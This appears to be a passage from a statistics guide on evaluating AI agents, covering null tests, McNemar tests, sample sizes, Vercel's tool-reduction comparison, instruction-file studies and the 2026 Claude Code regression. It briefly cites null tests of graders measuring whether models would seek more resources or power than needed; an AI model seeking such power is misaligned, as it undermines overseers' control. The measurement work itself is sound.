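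Disagreement between judges matters less if the shop uses the same judge all year and only wants to know whether the flagged rate changed. It matters fully if the shop publishes a failure rate or replaces the judge mid-year. Averaging several judges doesn't show that they are right, since all of them may miss the same kind of failure. Messing leaves the question of whether the judges are right to comparisons with human labels or known answers.

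### Comparing an unchanged system with itself

An operator can test the whole measuring procedure with a null test, which means measuring an unchanged system twice and comparing the results as if something had changed. The true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports null tests of 40 combinations of model and settings. Each combination answered the same questions twice, and a language model graded the answers. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than it needs, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

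One null test shows very little about whether the intervals are too narrow, since even intervals that are far too narrow include zero most of the time. Forty tests show more, but two misses in 40 are still compatible with intervals that miss up to 17% of the time.

Null tests can also show where the noise comes from. When Kaplan had the grader score 600 stored answers a second time, it gave the same verdict on 98.5% of them. Nearly all the noise came from the models answering differently each time, so asking more questions would reduce the noise more than finding a better grader would.

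A null test covers only what the operator lets vary. Kaplan's two samples came from the same session, but the same unmodified model gave results up to about three points apart on different server instances. An operator who compares March with August should therefore run the null test across sessions, with the servers and grader versions that each real measurement would use.

It also can't reveal a grader that makes the same mistakes both times. Such mistakes cancel only partly when one compares a model before and after a change, even if they stay the same, contrary to Kaplan's argument that they cancel out. With 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a real two-point fall in the failure rate is measured as about 1.5 points. Fiedler's biology test shows that a grader's mistakes can also depend on the model it is grading, in which case they may not cancel at all.

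Zhang and Esposito had a natural null test in their records. On 23 April a vendor launched a new model, but Zara kept running on its old one. The index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date, compared with 0.20 around the real update eleven days earlier. The rate of critical failures rose by 4.0 points, but two of the four batches in this comparison were also used in the one for the real update. A clean null test needs two periods with no real change during or between them.

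## What can a small set of controlled tasks show?

A deployment's records from different months cover different requests, so comparing them isn't fair even if the grading is perfect. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the old and new versions of an agent the same tasks. But somebody has to write the tasks and check the answers, so such tests are often small.

### Vercel's five queries

The web-hosting company Vercel has an agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing queries in the database language SQL. In December 2025, Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* described a much simpler version. The published code for the old version lists 17 tools, for jobs such as searching the catalogue and checking a query's syntax. The new version has two. One runs SQL, and the other runs ordinary shell commands, which the model uses to search the files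 that describe the data. Vercel tried both versions, with the same model, on five queries:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Exact 95% interval for the success rate | 28% to 99% | 48% to 100% |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens (pieces of text processed) | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

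Vercel presents the first row as a rise from 80% to 100%, based on five queries. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed on all five about 33% of the time, so this result can't establish whether the new version is far more reliable than the old one or no more reliable.

The savings in time and tokens are more convincing because each query gives a measurement instead of a pass or a failure, the differences are large, and an agent that takes fewer steps should finish sooner. On one query, the old version failed after 724 seconds, while the new version answered in 141 seconds. If the averages cover all five queries, this one accounts for about 59% of the time saved, but the new version was still about 2.6 times as fast on the other four.

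Vercel reports that the old version averaged about 12 steps, but that average can't cover all five queries. The old version took 100 steps on the query it failed, which alone would bring the average to 20. Vercel doesn't explain the difference or report any repeated runs. Running each query a few more times would show how much the times vary when nothing changes.

The comparison also can't show which change mattered. Besides the tools, Vercel removed much of the prompt engineering, the context management and the hand-written code that selected information for the model. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) kept the task, model, starting state and injected faults the same and changed only the tool interface. Tools designed to make repeated actions safe cut duplicate actions by 57 percentage points. Richer tools helped in that experiment, but this doesn't contradict Vercel's result,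 because d0 looks up data while many of Wang's agents changed it.

### Counting disagreements

The exact McNemar test compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks. It uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, because tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each task the test uses is equally likely to favour either one.

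The test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the versions are equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. The two-sided test counts lopsided splits in either direction, since the new version could also have been worse.

Vercel's new version passed all five queries and the old version failed one, so the two versions disagree on only one query. A single disagreement always favours one version, so the p-value is 1. If the old version had failed all five queries, the most lopsided result possible, the p-value would still have been 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. No result on five tasks could therefore have reached the 5% level with this test.

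| Disagreements, all favouring one version | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Six disagreements in the same direction are enough. If one goes the other way, the new version needs eight in its favour.

The last column shows the mid-p test, a less cautious variant of the exact test that gives half weight to the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it over the exact test. In their calculations for 10 to 100 pairs, the exact test gave false positives barely more than 3% of the time, although it is designed to allow 5%. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 scenarios. Among 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant, seven developed it and one lost it, which gives a p-value of 0.070 with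 the exact test and 0.039 with the mid-p test.

Under the mid-p test, the result would be significant if one version passed all five tasks and the other failed all five. But Fagerland and colleagues didn't check the test's false positive rate for samples as small as five pairs, where it can reach 6.25% if the versions disagree on every task. The choice of test hardly matters for Vercel's actual result, since its mid-p value is 0.5.

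Comparing times instead of passes and failures doesn't remove the limit on the p-value. The permutation test in Chandrahas's library calculates how large the average difference would be if the labels "old" and "new" were swapped at random within each task. Five tasks allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is again 2/32, or 0.0625.

### Why pairing helps

Some tasks are hard for every version of an agent. If two versions try different tasks, one may score lower just because it got more of the hard ones. Giving both versions the same tasks largely removes this effect.

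Miller expresses this with standard errors, which measure how much a result would typically vary from sample to sample. If two versions, A and B, try different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If they try the same tasks, it is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their scores across tasks. An evaluator can get the same result by computing the difference on each task, taking the standard deviation of those differences, and dividing it by the square root of the number of tasks.

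Suppose the refund shop replays 200 old requests with both prompts. The old prompt gets 180 right and the new prompt gets 190, fixing 12 failures and introducing two. An unpaired analysis, which uses only the two totals, gives the five-point improvement a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 10.1. A paired analysis reduces the standard error to 1.8 points and gives an interval from 1.4 to 8.6, which excludes zero. The shop can run the paired analysis only if it keeps the results for each request.

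Tasks may still resemble each other within groups, such as product lines. Miller's clustered version starts with each task's difference minus the average difference. The evaluator adds these deviations within each group, squares the group totals and adds the squares:

SE = √(sum of squared group totals)/number of tasks

Suppose the 200 requests come from 20 product lines with ten requests each. Ten of the 12 improvements are gift-card refunds, the other two share a second product line, and the two new failures share a third. The standard error rises to 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 15. The new prompt seems to have fixed gift-card refunds, but that is little evidence of how it affects other product lines.

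### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an operator can calculate how many tasks it needs. For the conventional 5% level and 80% power, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance that one task contributes. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise from 90% to 95% success. If each version gets different tasks, V is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.1375. This gives about 430 tasks per version, or 860 in all.

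When both versions try the same tasks, V depends on how often their results differ. If the new version fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 1%, V is 0.06 + 0.01 − 0.05², or 0.0675. The shop then needs about 210 tasks, each tried once by both versions. The exact McNemar test is more conservative and would require roughly 230.

The saving depends on the tasks differing in difficulty. If every failure were pure chance, the new version would appear to fix 9.5% of tasks and break 4.5%. V would be 0.1375 again, and the shop would need 430 shared tasks. To find out which case applies, the shop can run the old version twice on a few dozen tasks and check whether the same ones fail.

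Detecting smaller differences takes far more tasks. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions under favourable assumptions. For an agent that already succeeds 98% of the time, detecting a rise to 99% takes about 2,300 tasks per version if each version is tested on different tasks. Testing both versions on the same tasks might halve that number, but few operators have 1,000 checked tasks.

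### A controlled test of popular advice

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes a software project and its conventions. Agent developers recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public projects include one. Evidence that the files help agents solve tasks was largely anecdotal until Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*.

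One study used 300 programming tasks from popular projects without instruction files and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Four combinations of agent and model tried each task once without a file and once with a file the agent had generated. They also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' file. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests.

| Comparison | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
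|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file | 300 | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Generated file against no file | 138 | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file | 138 | +2.4 points | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file | 138 | about +4 points | 0.038 |

The generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and chance can't plausibly explain that increase. The agents followed the files' instructions, running more tests, reading more code, and using the Python tool uv about 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. But descriptions of a project's organisation did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

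Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that instruction files don't improve performance, but their data don't rule out a gain of several points from files written by developers. The measured gain for these files was 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21, which corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +6 points. Only one of the four comparisons showed a significant difference. Holm's correction, a standard method for multiple comparisons, would multiply its p-value by four, to 0.15, so it would no longer be significant.

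A smaller study also found no clear benefit from giving coding agents project information. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code 15 tasks and Codex 17, and ran each task three times under each of three conditions: no project information, the full instruction file, and a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs under these conditions, respectively, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%.

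Khatri estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but concedes that so few tasks can't establish this reliably. In a simulation with 17 tasks, the study's design detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Most tasks always passed or always failed, whatever the condition, so only a handful could show a difference.

The logs were more informative about speed. In one project, the instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without project information, 2.4 times with the instruction file, and 1.7 times with the reference pages. With either the file or the pages, it also finished about 24% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks and has a p-value of 0.125, but, as with Vercel's time savings, the logs suggest a possible cause, in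 this case fewer full test runs.

### More tasks or more runs

Gloaguen and colleagues spread their runs over 438 tasks, while Khatri ran far fewer tasks three times each. Miller's sample-size formula shows what each choice buys. It splits the variance V into two parts:

V = ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each version's results vary between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Repeating tasks reduces only the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B².

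Miller gives an example with 198 tasks, in which the variance across tasks of the expected score difference between two versions (ω²) is 1/9, and the variance between runs of the same task (σ²) is 1/6 for each version. Raising the number of runs per task (K) from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5, but it requires 1,980 runs of each version. Using those runs on 1,980 different tasks would lower it to 4.2 points.

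If new tasks cost nothing, one run per task is therefore the best use of a fixed number of runs. In practice a task needs a description, a test environment and a way of checking the answer. If preparing a task costs as much as C runs of both versions, the best number of runs per task is about

K = √(C × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²)

With Miller's variances, the shop should run each task six times with each version if preparing a task costs as much as 12 pairs of runs. If it can take tasks from its own records at almost no cost, it should run each task once with each version.

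Messing tested different ways of dividing a budget on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the budget first for more questions and then for different wordings of the prompt.

Khatri likewise recommends more tasks instead of more repeats and estimates that detecting a 10-point effect takes 120 to 200 tasks. But the claim that repeats "barely" help goes too far. In Khatri's simulation, going from three to ten runs per task raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Repeats can help a lot when an agent's results vary between runs, but they can't make 17 tasks representative.

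A few repeats are useful even when tasks are cheap. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task gave the same result, one run per task would give the exact score. But an evaluator who runs each task only once can't know whether the results would repeat, so the paper recommends spending part of the budget on repeats and choosing which tasks to repeat before seeing any results.

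These repeats also give the σ² in Miller's formula. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. So if the two runs disagree on 10% of tasks, σ² is about 0.05.

### What more data cannot repair

Testing a new prompt only on tasks that the old one failed can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the shop replays 200 requests with an agent that fails 10% of the time at random, then tries a new prompt on the 20 failures and gets 18 right. The result looks like a rise from 0 to 90%, with a McNemar p-value below 1 in 100,000, but the old prompt would probably have done just as well on a second attempt because the original failures were partly bad luck. To compare the prompts fairly on these requests, the shop has to run both again, and even then the result applies only to requests that the old prompt had already failed.

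Selecting tasks of middling difficulty can make a test more sensitive, but a gain measured on those tasks will usually be larger than the gain in everyday use. Khatri screened 84 tasks for ones that Codex sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because a task that an agent always passes or always fails can't reveal an improvement. But difficulty depended on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six had mixed results for only one agent.

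An operator who keeps editing a prompt until all 20 test tasks pass has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks, so the final score will overstate how well the agent handles new ones. The usual remedy is to set some tasks aside and use them once, after the last edit. If the operator edits the prompt again after seeing the results, those tasks have become part of the tuning too. Wang finalized the benchmark before running the language models on it and named the seven main comparisons in advance.

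An agent with a true success rate of 80% will pass five out of five tasks about a third of the time. If a team tries ten variants that all have this success rate, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Nothing in Vercel's post suggests that the company chose its agent this way, but readers can't rule out this kind of selection unless a report states how many variants the team tried.

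Chandrahas shows that the problem persists even with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models by score involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone, but were not after Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the analysis was unpaired. A paired analysis might have distinguished more of the models.

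A small set of tasks may not represent the work an agent usually does. Vercel calls its five queries representative but doesn't say how it chose them. It also warns that the new design worked only because the company's data were already well documented. A month later, Ankur Goyal of the evaluation company Braintrust tested the broader idea that shell commands are all an agent needs. Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* reports the results on questions about software issues. An agent that queried a database with SQL scored 100%, while one that had only shell commands scored 53% and took nine times as long. This doesn't refute the December result, because d0 had kept its SQL tool. An agent with both tools also scored 100%, but used about twice as many tokens as the one with SQL alone.

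After investigating the shell agent's failures, the team sped up the shell software and corrected the expected answers to five questions. The gap then narrowed considerably. The corrections were probably right, but checking only failed answers favours the agent that failed more often. It also misses wrong answers that were marked correct because the answer key had the same error. The SQL agent got its perfect score before the corrections, so it had presumably matched some of the faulty answers. An evaluator who finds an error in the answer key should check every agent's answers to the affected questions, including those marked correct.

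Anthropic studied how computing resources affect agents' benchmark scores in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran a benchmark of command-line tasks under six resource allocations, and agents scored six points higher with the largest than with the smallest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. If the old version of an agent runs on a laptop and the new one on a large server, running more tasks will measure the combined effect of the version and the hardware more precisely, but it won't separate the two.

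Technical issues can also change which tasks are scored. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. The missing 23 could move a score by up to 4.6 points, depending on whether the models would have solved them. A comparison with another model should use only the 477 problems that both attempted.

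### What small sets do well

One task is enough to check whether a specific failure has been fixed. Suppose the shop's agent pays a particular forbidden refund in all ten attempts before a fix and in none of ten after it. If the fix had no effect, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 90,000 comparisons. The result applies only to that request, which is the one the shop wanted to check.

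The shop needs to repeat a task more times when the failure is intermittent. By the rule of three, ten clean attempts are enough if the agent used to make the mistake 30% of the time, but about 30 are needed if it used to make it 10% of the time.

A small set can also detect a very large improvement. If the old and new versions of an agent attempt the same 20 tasks, a change that fixes 40% of them on average and breaks none has an 87% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar test. For a change that fixes 20% on average, the chance is 20%. An early prototype may well improve by 40 percentage points in a week, but an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 10.

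Small sets can also catch large regressions. If the old version reliably passes 20 tasks and the new one also passes them all, the new version probably breaks fewer than 14% of such tasks. Such a test would reveal a missing permission or a broken tool before customers ran into it, but would usually miss a change that breaks 2% of requests. Even Anthropic's evaluations have missed a regression.

Anthropic first tested Claude Code on narrow tasks that checked, for example, whether it was concise and edited files properly, and later added tests of more complex behaviour. Narrow tests make it easier to see what has broken. Vercel's tool succeeded on all five of its test queries, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below 55% on similar queries. That may have been enough for an internal tool whose users could still ask an analyst.

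## When does a before-and-after comparison show that a change worked?

A before-and-after comparison shows that a change to an agent worked only if nothing else that affects failures differed between the two periods. Operators compare a live agent's failure rates before and after a change, in addition to running test tasks, because a small set of tests misses small changes in the failure rate and includes only requests that somebody thought of. The comparison uses the earlier failure rate in place of the rate the agent would have had in the later weeks without the change, which nobody can observe.

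### Why failures can fall when a fix does nothing

Results may improve after a change because something else changed at the same time. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists version 2.1.113 on 17 April 2026 and version 2.1.114 the next day. If a user rewrote a project's instruction file that week and got better results, the cause could have been the new instructions, either release, or something else.

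Failures may have been falling before the change. Suppose a shop's agent failed 12, 11, 10 and 9 times in the four weeks before it got a new prompt, and 8, 7, 6 and 5 times in the four weeks after. The weekly average fell by 38%, from 10.5 to 6.5, but failures were already falling by one a week, and the same numbers would have followed if that trend had continued without the new prompt.

The failure rate may have fallen after the change because the requests became easier. Suppose a shop's agent gets 1% of ordinary refunds and 5% of gift refunds wrong. If gifts make up half of the requests in January and a tenth in March, its failure rate falls from 3% to 1.4%. The shop can correct for this by computing a failure rate for each type of request and averaging those rates with the same weights in both months, but only for types that it records.

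An agent's failure rate can fall without any change to the agent, because staff learn which requests confuse it and stop passing those on. Familiarity can also make an agent look worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that users get used to what once felt magical, expect more, and notice more flaws. That would affect opinions and complaints more than a count of wrong payments. A new grader can change even that count, just as a stricter reviewer at micro1 changed interview scores.

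### Acting after a bad week

Suppose failures average five a week and vary only by chance. One week there are ten, and the team responds with a fix. Even if the fix does nothing, the team should expect about five failures the next week, half as many as before. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an unusually bad result is partly bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

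If an agent's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of five a week, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution. A given week then has a 3.2% chance of ten or more failures, and a year has an 81% chance of at least one such week. After a week with ten failures, the next week has a 97% chance of fewer than ten and a 62% chance of five or fewer. A team that makes changes only after bad weeks will therefore nearly always see an improvement, even if the changes have no effect.

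A bad week can also have a lasting cause, such as a confusing new product. The expected count for the next week is then roughly

mean + r × (this week's count − mean)

where r is the correlation between successive weeks. If r is 0, the expected count is five. If r is 0.4, it is seven, a 30% drop without any fix.

The team can avoid most of the problem by comparing the weeks after the fix with the average of the previous six months, rather than with the bad week that prompted the fix. A company that always repairs its worst agent needs the same precaution. If it runs 20 equally good agents that average five failures a week, the worst will have nine or ten in a typical week.

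### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. The best-known complaint was an issue on GitHub (number 42796) from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD. TechRadar quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the episode, Laurenzo filed the issue and another developer, Ben Vanik, supplied the data analysis. Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude analyse 6,852 log files from his own Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. Nearly every measure got worse:

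| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik blamed a cut in thinking, the reasoning that Claude writes out before it acts. In early March, Anthropic began removing the text of this reasoning from users' logs. The share of reasoning blocks with hidden text in Vanik's logs rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March. A public report of worse quality appeared on 8 March. Each block carries a signature whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning (0.97), so Vanik could estimate how much Claude had reasoned even after the text disappeared. The estimated median length had already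 fallen by 67% by late February. Vanik concluded that Anthropic had cut the reasoning and then hidden the cut. In the Hacker News discussion that Cherny joined, he added that the cut varied with the load on Anthropic's servers.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team disputed part of this. He replied that hiding the text changes only the display, not the amount of reasoning, so an analysis of the logs may have mistaken hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning. Hidden text can't explain the February decline, because the text was still visible then. Cherny pointed instead to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with the model Opus 4.6 on 9 February that varies the amount of reasoning from turn to turn. He also pointed to a lower default for "effort", the setting that trades reasoning against speed.

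On 23 April, Anthropic published its own explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic blamed three changes: the lower default effort, a bug and a new instruction. To save time and money, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it do so again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The new instruction was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, at most 100 in the final response.

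| Date in 2026 | Change | Proposed as a cause by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 arrives with adaptive thinking | Cherny |
| 4 March (3 March according to Cherny) | Default effort drops from high to medium; reversed on 7 April | Cherny and the postmortem |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning disappears from logs | Vanik, as a cover for less reasoning; Cherny disagrees |
| 26 March | Bug discards earlier reasoning; fixed on 10 April | The postmortem |
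| 16 April | Instruction limits message length; reversed on 20 April | The postmortem |

### What Vanik's logs could and could not settle

The logs are good evidence that the agent's work on these projects had gotten worse. Reading fewer files before an edit isn't a failure in itself, but several measures moved in the same direction, and most of them are simple counts. Anthropic also confirmed that Claude Code had faults in March.

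The logs were not enough to establish the cause, and none of the proposed causes fits the dates perfectly. By the last week of February, the number of files read per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 3.2, about three quarters of its total drop to 2.0. The hidden reasoning and the lower default effort both came too late to explain that early decline. The bug began a week before Vanik's data end, and the length limit came two weeks after they end. Anthropic's three changes therefore explain little of the decline in Vanik's logs, although they may well explain what other users noticed later.

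Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking fits the dates better, because Vanik's baseline for the amount of reasoning ends on 8 February, the day before Cherny's date for the change. *Thinking Depth Regression* also reports that Cherny examined five sessions from another user, who had set effort to high, and found that Claude had invented facts on turns with no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. But the postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause, and Vanik said the problem occurred with adaptive thinking switched off and effort at the maximum. He didn't say when he had chosen those settings, so it isn't clear which sessions they covered.

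Vanik's own work changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March he moved to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects. Agents on new projects may read and edit differently, and a person watching ten sessions will interrupt them differently. The early baseline also rests on much less data. His percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks of data and about 15,000 in the 16 days from 8 March.

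Some of the most dramatic figures are the least reliable. Vanik reports 80 times as many requests to Anthropic's servers in March as in February, for about the same number of prompts. His table lists 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests. Every prompt should need at least one request, so most of February's requests are almost certainly missing from the logs. *Thinking Depth Regression* nevertheless repeats the corresponding rise in estimated cost, from $345 to $42,121 a month, and attributes it to correcting bad output.

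Vanik also wrote a hook that scans Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes Claude keep working. He reports that it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he built it because of the problem and added each phrase after an incident. Unless he ran the finished list over his older logs, which he doesn't mention, the zero may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

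The evidence that reasoning depended on server load is weak. Before 8 March, the hour of the day with the most reasoning had a median signature 2.6 times as long as the hour with the least. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, but the top hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another that had 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

### Why Anthropic did not see the problem at first

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Code reviews and several kinds of automated tests had also failed to catch the bug. Anthropic took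 more than a week to find the cause. It now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

Anthropic had also tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. This was a controlled comparison on fixed tasks, so no other change in April could explain the drop. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error, and it reports only the evaluation that showed a drop. Repeated runs of an unchanged 500-task benchmark can differ by that much. The drop is less likely to be chance because it appeared in both models, though both were tested on the same evaluation.

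Anthropic had a different kind of evidence for the other two changes. It could trace how the bug made the code discard reasoning, so no statistics are needed to explain the forgetfulness users described. When it lowered the effort level, it already knew from its own tests that medium effort was slightly less capable, and it accepted that loss in exchange for speed. It didn't publish failure rates for live sessions before and after any of the three changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. InfoQ (2026) notes that users also raised a possible cause the postmortem doesn't address, which is that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

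Anthropic's early caution wasn't unreasonable. When users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse, Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that the company had found no widespread issues and had not changed the model, The Decoder reported. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but he was writing about a real case, in which a faulty update degraded some of Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Complaints can therefore show that something needs investigating, but a fall in complaints is poor evidence of a repair, because people who leave usually stop complaining. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions.

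### Better designs within one deployment

An **interrupted time series** uses many periods before and after the change instead of two averages. The operator fits a line to the earlier periods, extends it, and measures how far the later periods depart from it. A common model is

failures in week t = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − T)

T is the first week with the change, and "after" is 0 before week T and 1 from then on. The existing trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. In the shop whose failures fell by one every week, c and d are both zero. This design accounts for a steady trend, and a long baseline reduces the influence of one bad week. The result is still valid only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else that affects failures happened in week T.

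Vanik's data show how easily the first assumption can fail. In the four full weeks of February, Claude read 6.3, 5.2, 2.8 and 3.2 files per edit. A straight line through these points falls below zero by the week of 16 March, which is impossible. A constant percentage decline would have brought the ratio to about 0.7 by the week of 30 March, but it was actually 1.6. Taken literally, that gap would suggest that the March changes made Claude read more. Four weeks are far too few to establish a trend, and this one was bound to level off.

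A **comparison series** is a second record that the change could not have affected. Suppose the shop's agent also answers questions about deliveries, using a prompt that stays the same. After the shop edits the refund prompt, refund failures fall from 2.5% to 1.5%, while delivery failures fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. The estimated effect of the edit is the difference between the two falls, 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that moves both rates equally, such as an update to the underlying model. It assumes that both rates would have fallen by the same number of points without the edit. If the operator instead assumes that they would have fallen by the same percentage, refund failures would have reached 2.0% anyway, and the estimated effect is 0.5 points.

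In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter asked Vanik whether he had run the same prompts through his subscription and through Anthropic's API, the service for developers. According to Anthropic, none of its three changes affected the API, so the API would have made a good comparison series. Vanik's report doesn't include this test. Another commenter used Claude in a different harness that had barely changed since December, found it unusable too, and concluded that the harness wasn't to blame. Using that harness as a comparison series was sound, but the commenter reported only an impression of quality, not counts.

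In a **placebo-date test**, the operator repeats the analysis on the existing record as if the change had happened on other dates, when nothing changed. Suppose the shop compares the four weeks before and after each of 40 such dates and finds a drop at least as large as the real one at two of them. Counting the real date, three of 41 dates show a drop that large, or about 7%. The test guards against mistaking ordinary variation for an effect, but it can't rule out that something else happened on the real date. It also assumes that nothing changed on the other dates, which is hard to know when a vendor can change the model or harness without notice. When the periods overlap, the comparisons share data, so 40 of them are less informative than 40 independent ones.

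According to VentureBeat, the company BridgeMind announced on 12 April that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark, and called this proof that the model was "nerfed". By Anthropic's dates, two of the three Claude Code faults had been fixed by then and the third had not begun, which makes 12 April an accidental placebo date. If BridgeMind ran the new test shortly before its announcement, none of the three faults can explain the drop. In that case, either there was another fault, or the two tests differed in tasks, settings or chance.

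In a **staggered rollout**, different parts of the deployment get the change at different times. The shop might switch one product line to the new prompt every three weeks. If failures fall in each line just after its own switch, any other explanation would require a separate coincidence for each line. The shop should choose the order at random, because starting with the worst line would bring back regression to the mean. Four lines have 24 possible orders, so if the prompt does nothing, the chance that the actual order fits the data better than all the others is at most one in 24. With three lines, that limit is one in six. The design assumes that the effect appears soon after each switch and doesn't spread to lines that are still waiting.

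Anthropic's three changes reached different users at different times, which made the overall result look like a broad, inconsistent decline. Someone who knows which sessions received which change can use those differences in timing to compare sessions with and without a change over the same period. Vanik could have made a small comparison of this kind, because his logs for 7 and 8 March contained both hidden and visible reasoning, with signature lengths for each. A large gap between those lengths would have been evidence against Cherny's claim that hiding the text changed only the display, provided that harder sessions weren't more likely to have their reasoning hidden. The report doesn't include this comparison.

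**Random assignment** is the strongest of these designs. The software randomly assigns each new session to the old or the new version, so neither tends to get easier requests or more skilled users. Both versions run during the same weeks, so a trend, seasonal change or vendor update affects both. Regression to the mean also affects both equally, so a bad week before the test doesn't bias the comparison.

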